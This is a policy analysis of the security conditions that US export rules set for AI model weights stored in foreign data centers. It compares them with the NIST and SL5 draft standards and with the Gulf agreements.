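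The threat of revocation could even have discouraged companies from reporting breaches. A company that found an intruder might have feared that telling BIS would draw attention to its mistakes and cost it billions of dollars in chips. BIS could have promised lighter treatment for companies that reported promptly, but the conditions include no such promise.

Companies that stored weights under License Exception AIA without VEU status were subject to none of the duties in the table. They risked the ordinary penalties for breaking export law but had no VEU status to lose.

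### Who supported the rule and who objected

BIS (2025) recorded 67 public comments on the whole rule, of which the security conditions were a small part. CNAS, a Washington think tank, submitted *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) in April. The paper endorsed the rule's core national security aims and argued that the rule, despite its risks, could help manage unwanted transfers of technology to adversaries. This endorsement doesn't mean CNAS thought every security provision was strong enough.

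Anthropic also supported the rule in a submission that month. It wanted BIS to lower the number of chips that companies in most countries could buy without a license, and it asked for more enforcement funding. These proposals would have made smuggling harder but would not have helped protect data centers from hacking.

Much of the opposition concerned chip sales. Many people in the US tech industry warned that the rule would disrupt and harm American companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to the limits on chips for countries such as Poland and India but supported security standards for the data centers that received them. A large cloud company can easily accept such standards because it already pays for guards, audits and a security team.

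Compliance would have cost small operators more relative to the value of their chips. If it costs $5 million a year, that is 0.3 percent of the chips' value for a data center with 50,000 chips worth $1.5 billion, and about 17 percent for one with 1,000 chips worth $30 million. BIS spared many small buyers this cost, because orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license. The exemption did not cover storing controlled model weights.

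Defenders of the conditions can reply that a common minimum standard is worth some burden. The White House listed "raising AI security standards" among the rule's benefits. The minimum would have mattered most for small cloud companies that would otherwise have kept ordinary commercial security and competed on price. Even SL2 would be a real improvement for a company with unpatched servers and shared passwords.

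The opposite criticism, that the floor was too low, follows from RAND's 2024 warning that sufficient security could require new investments immediately if AI improved quickly. A certificate can do harm if it persuades a developer to send its best model to a data center that an ordinary state operation could breach. The yearly attestation under paragraph 14 could have had this effect, because a customer or executive might read "FedRAMP High" as protection against every attacker.

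BIS could realistically have started with weaker requirements and tightened them later only if it had announced the later standard from the start, with dates. It could amend its own rule, and it had some time because it believed that the control didn't yet cover any model, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). But some of RAND's SL4 measures, such as output limits built into hardware and audits of the code inside every device, can take years to develop. A company that had just built a data center to the first standard would also have lobbied hard against a stricter one.

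Gibson Dunn raised a separate doubt about enforcement, which stricter requirements would not have resolved. The firm wrote that BIS's use of rules covering foreign-made products had arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States. It was unclear whether foreign developers would learn that the new rule covered their models, or would submit to US licensing if they did.

### Was the copy in the United States any safer?

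If a developer keeps the same model in Virginia and in Mumbai, strict rules for Mumbai may simply send a thief to Virginia.

In January 2025 no general federal rule set minimum security for a private developer's weights inside the United States. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but it set no standard, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The leading companies had also voluntarily promised the White House in 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased weights. Many kept their own security policies, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, but in 2023 someone still broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs, according to the same article.

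California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, two weeks before BIS's storage conditions formally came due. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum standard for that security.

The diffusion rule did little to protect copies of model weights kept in the United States, because storing a file in Virginia isn't an export. Letting a foreign employee see controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from the listed countries. Paragraph 14 refers to "the VEU's datacenters" without excluding American ones, so BIS might have argued that a US company with VEU status had to bring its American data centers up to the same standard. The company could have answered that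 VEU status concerns exports to data centers abroad. The rule placed no such duty on a developer without VEU status.

How much this weakens the case for rules for foreign sites depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from the US site and a 30 percent chance at one foreign site, and can attack only one of them. Making the foreign site as secure as the US site cuts the risk of theft from 30 to 10 percent. Reducing the chance at the foreign site to 1 percent would not lower the overall risk any further, because the state would attack the US site instead.

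The result changes if the state can attack every site. With one US site and five foreign ones, each with an independent 10 percent chance of theft, the state has a 47 percent chance of getting at least one copy. If stricter rules cut the chance at each foreign site to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to 14 percent. By RAND's estimate of how many ordinary operations a leading state can run each year, it could easily make six attempts. The argument about the weakest copy therefore applies best to a rare top-priority operation, which a state might mount against only one site.

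BIS's actual conditions were probably not strict enough for this objection to count heavily against them. Leading developers already seem to have protected their weights at home at least as well as the conditions required abroad, so the foreign copy would often have been the easier target. The objection has more force against a future rule that required SL4 at foreign data centers but set no security requirements for those in the United States.

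The argument that a single failure defeats the controls is weak against the chip rules, because a smuggler who gets 1,000 chips from Malaysia still wants the next 1,000 from Thailand. It is stronger for model weights, because someone who already has one copy gains almost nothing from a second copy of the same weights.

BIS accepted the idea of equal treatment elsewhere in the rule. Paragraph 7 allowed VEUs to sell access to AI models and computing power for running them, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing resources in the United States. It made no similar commitment for storing weights, where equal treatment would have required a security standard for American data centers too.

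## What do stronger standards add, and could a foreign facility meet them?

The United States has no finished security standard for AI data centers, at home or abroad, but drafts and studies from 2026 show what one might contain. The strictest is a draft for SL5, the level RAND meant to defend against top-priority state operations. It would close many of the gaps in BIS's conditions, but a data center that serves customers over the internet can't meet it, and serving customers is the main reason to keep weights abroad. A foreign site could still be much more secure than BIS required if the host government cooperated.

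### Why ordinary standards fit AI data centers poorly

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue behind BIS's conditions, with the needs of a data center that a single company owns and uses to train leading models. It found that the standards work well for their intended systems, but that none was designed for AI training.

Ordinary network security focuses on the edge of the network, where a firewall can inspect whatever enters or leaves. Inside a training cluster, chips exchange huge volumes of data over special networks that have no inspection points. An intruder who has taken over one server may therefore reach others unnoticed. This gap probably matters more for sabotage than for theft, because a thief still has to get the weights out of the data center, and a limit on outgoing data works even if the company can't see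 what is happening inside.

Checkpoints are another weak spot. A company saves these copies of a model during training so it can resume after a failure, and a thief who steals one gets the model as it was at that stage. The diffusion rule kept most training in allied countries, but fine-tuning abroad creates checkpoints too. A company that saved one every hour for a week and deleted none would have 168 copies to guard.

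The foundation also points out that containing an intruder is expensive. If 50,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, shutting them down for a day costs $2.4 million, so a manager who gets an ambiguous alarm has a strong reason to wait.

The foundation proposes an overlay, a document that keeps an existing set of controls and adds instructions for a particular kind of system. It would start from NIST's high-impact baseline and specify where chip networks and management controllers need different controls. BIS had done a rough version of this by adding paragraph 15 to FedRAMP High. An overlay would make the controls fit the technology better, but it would protect against states only if whoever writes it also decides which state operations it has to stop.

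### What NIST has drafted

NIST has started with the computers, publishing an initial draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) on 27 July 2026 and taking comments until 25 September. The paper compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

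Guo and Tomlinson describe 14 kinds of threats and challenges, several of which apply to a rented data hall abroad. If the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Malicious firmware can survive reinstallation of the operating system. The model's owner, the operator and the customers also have reasons to distrust one another, which is a bigger problem when the operator is a foreign company.

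Much of the advice, such as logging prompts and answers and checking every request, overlaps with the NSA guide that BIS adopted. The more useful additions are confidential computing and continuous automated checks. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that the results of such checks could build trust among users, operators and exporters. At a foreign site, the checks could also cover the long gap between yearly attestations.

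The draft mentions state attackers twice in passing, as a threat to the hardware supply chain and to the gateway that handles outside requests. It doesn't specify how capable an attacker the recommendations should stop. It includes limits on outgoing data only as an option for some high-security sites and gives no figures for them. It also leaves the building, the cooling and power controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. A company could follow all the advice and still not know whether it could resist an OC4 operation.

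### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 draft assumes an attack by an OC5 operation, the strongest of RAND's five classes of attacker. Like the foundation, Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from leading AI companies, government security specialists and data-center operators.

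Five of their requirements differ most from the diffusion rule.

| Subject | BIS's conditions | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Customers could reach the model over the internet | No connection to outside networks |
| Outgoing data | A cap that could rise with the business | A physical cap low enough to make theft impractical |
| AI chips | No protection required for weights in use | Chips that keep data hidden from the server around them |
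| Building | Three sections of a military standard | A wider set of rules for intelligence facilities, with shielding |
| Staff | Employment checks and an insider-threat program | Five levels of vetting, with repeat checks and work in pairs |

**Network.** The whole system is air-gapped, though it can include several buildings joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The weights stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Only tested and signed software can run in an enclave, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively. If AI systems conduct experiments, they do so outside the enclaves.

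A hardware device caps the rate at which data can leave the facility, so the cap holds even if an intruder has got past every other defense undetected. The draft gives no figure for the cap. For the theft of a model compressed to 125 gigabytes to take ten years, the cap would have to be about 400 bytes per second, enough to send text to two users at once. A company could stay under such a cap by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only final results. Anything larger would have to travel on encrypted drives. The idea works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs, and Thiergart and colleagues say a company would otherwise need different controls.

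**AI chips.** Paragraph 15 left the weights exposed to an intruder who controlled the server. Under the SL5 draft, the chip would decrypt the weights only inside itself and block the server's access to that part of its memory. Current products don't fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for their isolation, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. Current products also don't prevent an intruder from combining approved operations in a sequence that leaks data.

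**Building.** The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, and every entrance needs two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Where sensitive material is accessible in the room, guards must respond within 5 minutes, whereas BIS allows 15. Racks that hold weights need shielding that cuts the power of leaking signals by a factor of ten billion, though the standard leaves open whether full shielding is necessary.

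All staff fill out a private version of the US clearance questionnaire, and those with more access are also interviewed. Only people at the highest level can enter the protected area without an escort. They must enter in pairs, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, much as the NSA guide advised.

Meeting all of this would not be enough for SL5. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and many ordinary controls still have to be added. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough against a state, and whether any long-distance link is safe from one. It also allows a company's own security chief to certify the building, but leaves open whether that gives meaningful assurance.

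### How much time and money would SL5 take?

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That may be late, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Much of the delay comes from the chips, since designers have to include the security features before manufacturing begins.

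Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, doubts that companies will reach that level of security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind rivals that spend less on security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort over the next few years. Government agencies would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but can't train large ones. These sites could also house a model in an emergency, if a company discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection. Full-scale facilities would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

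Nevo puts the cost of this construction at tens of billions of dollars but doesn't say how much of that is for security rather than chips and buildings. Some of the proposal would be hard to buy at any price, because Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to test the sites every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and employees' logins. Nevo thinks commercial testers can't imitate a state well enough.

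More spending also wouldn't resolve the conflict between SL5 and serving customers online, because the draft allows no part of the protected network to be open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues can accept this because they expect the most advanced models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. If that is wrong, companies will want to sell access to the models they most need to isolate.

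A more realistic goal for a foreign data center is to move from BIS's minimum toward SL3 and then SL4. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, recommends a phased standard that begins with current best practice and ends with protection against sophisticated states. Governments could then specify a phase in their export conditions. Companies would know the later phases before construction, so they could include shielding and secure wiring from the start, which is cheaper than adding them afterward.

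### What changes when the building is abroad

According to IAPS, AI data centers are not on track to resist advanced state attackers, and those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. Some of the reasons are technical, and another is that many of the strongest safeguards depend on a friendly government.

The SL5 draft lists the screening of non-US citizens and staff in international offices as an open question. It also describes as unclear how much monitoring is feasible even in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. A company could send Americans instead. Keeping two fully vetted people in one room around the clock takes at least nine employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. A large site with several rooms might need dozens, all willing to live abroad, and every repair technician without the top level of vetting would need an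 escort.

Counterintelligence support is also harder to provide abroad. Nevo wants US agencies to warn companies about specific threats and to speed up clearances so that key staff can receive secret information. At a foreign site, the person who most needs the warning may be a local guard commander who can't get a clearance. US officials also could not reasonably ask the host country's intelligence service to investigate if that service were the suspect.

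Construction raises a similar problem. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation. A developer could guard against this by requiring American builders and inspecting every delivery, as the US government does for its own intelligence rooms abroad, but that would be very difficult in a finished hall rented from a local landlord. The safest foreign site would therefore probably be a new one, though building it would sacrifice some of the speed and convenience that make renting attractive.

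BIS could demand access as a condition of VEU status, but its inspectors can't force their way into a building in another country. The SL5 draft offers a partial substitute called remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to prove what firmware it is running. A developer in California could check that proof before sending the decryption key to a server in Mumbai. The check wouldn't reveal a bribed guard or a hole in the shielding, so someone would still have to visit.

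All of this needs the host state's consent. The state would have to accept foreign guards or inspectors and a building its own police couldn't freely enter. A close ally might agree to that for an American military site, but a government that sees a data center as part of its own AI industry has less reason to.

### What security did the Gulf agreements require?

The 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could show what the United States asks of a foreign partner in practice, but no detailed text of their security terms appears to be public.

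In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, that would meet "robust US security standards", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech, Commerce Says* (2025). KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that G42, a company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, was to build the cluster and operate it with several US companies. The diffusion rule might have allowed controlled weights there, depending on how much of the operation the US companies actually ran.

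That November the department authorized exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's leading AI company, if the companies met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has called the mandate vague and urged the department to publish the requirements.

The UAE company G42 has a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in March 2026, the State Department described the system as already operational. A 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 sets binding standards for cybersecurity and export controls, according to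 the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

These descriptions don't cover how the companies vet their staff, who guards the buildings or how fast data can leave. The private terms may be stricter or weaker than the diffusion rule. Outsiders can compare BIS's published conditions with RAND's lists, but they can't do the same for the Gulf terms.

The terms for the UAE may also matter less now because a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the country into Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that this gives G42 "near-unfettered access" to US AI technology and lets it host leading models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. It also warns that weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft because the US government now has less visibility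 and legal authority in the Gulf.

"Near-unfettered" seems too strong. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that only entities approved by BIS can access AI chips. The National Law Review (2026) says the rule widens license exceptions but keeps the underlying license requirements. BIS could therefore still ask about security before approving a company. Saudi Arabia didn't receive the same upgrade.

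### Keep the weights at home or build a US-controlled site abroad?

For the most sensitive weights, a developer could keep every copy in the United States or put one in a foreign facility under US control, such as on a military base. The second option would be much safer than a rented data hall, but the host government could still affect its security.

| | Weights in the United States | Weights in a US-controlled site abroad |
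|---|---|---|
| Local government | US law applies throughout | The host can cut power and cables, block roads or end the agreement |
| Staff | US agencies can help with vetting and investigations | Vetted Americans have to live abroad, or local staff need equivalent checks |
| Foreign customers | They depend on international cables and US policy | Service could continue if the cables to the United States failed |
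| Physical danger | Far from most current conflicts | Depends on the region, and a military base may itself be a target |
| Copies to protect | No extra foreign copy | At least one more |

Distance from users is often a weak reason to build data centers abroad. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from Virginia, so a signal in optical fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip. That delay would hardly bother someone waiting several seconds for a written answer, but it could matter for live conversation or controlling machines.

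Electricity and construction speed are better arguments, but the war with Iran has weakened them in the Gulf. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, versus two years in the United States. A six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year would together probably push returns below those in the United States.

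Some customers will still want a local copy. A foreign government may not want to depend on a service that Washington can switch off, and a bank may have to keep its records in the country. A US-controlled site would only partly satisfy them, because Washington could switch off that site too.

Like any other site, it would also fail the SL5 draft if it served the public online, even with American soldiers guarding it. An air-gapped site could serve only people inside the protected network, such as a military command that had to keep working after an attack on undersea cables. That use could justify an extra copy of the weights. For commercial customers, keeping the most sensitive weights in the United States looks better, although a copy in Virginia that served them online wouldn't meet SL5 either. A developer could place a less capable model near those customers and accept that some of them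 will want a more capable one.
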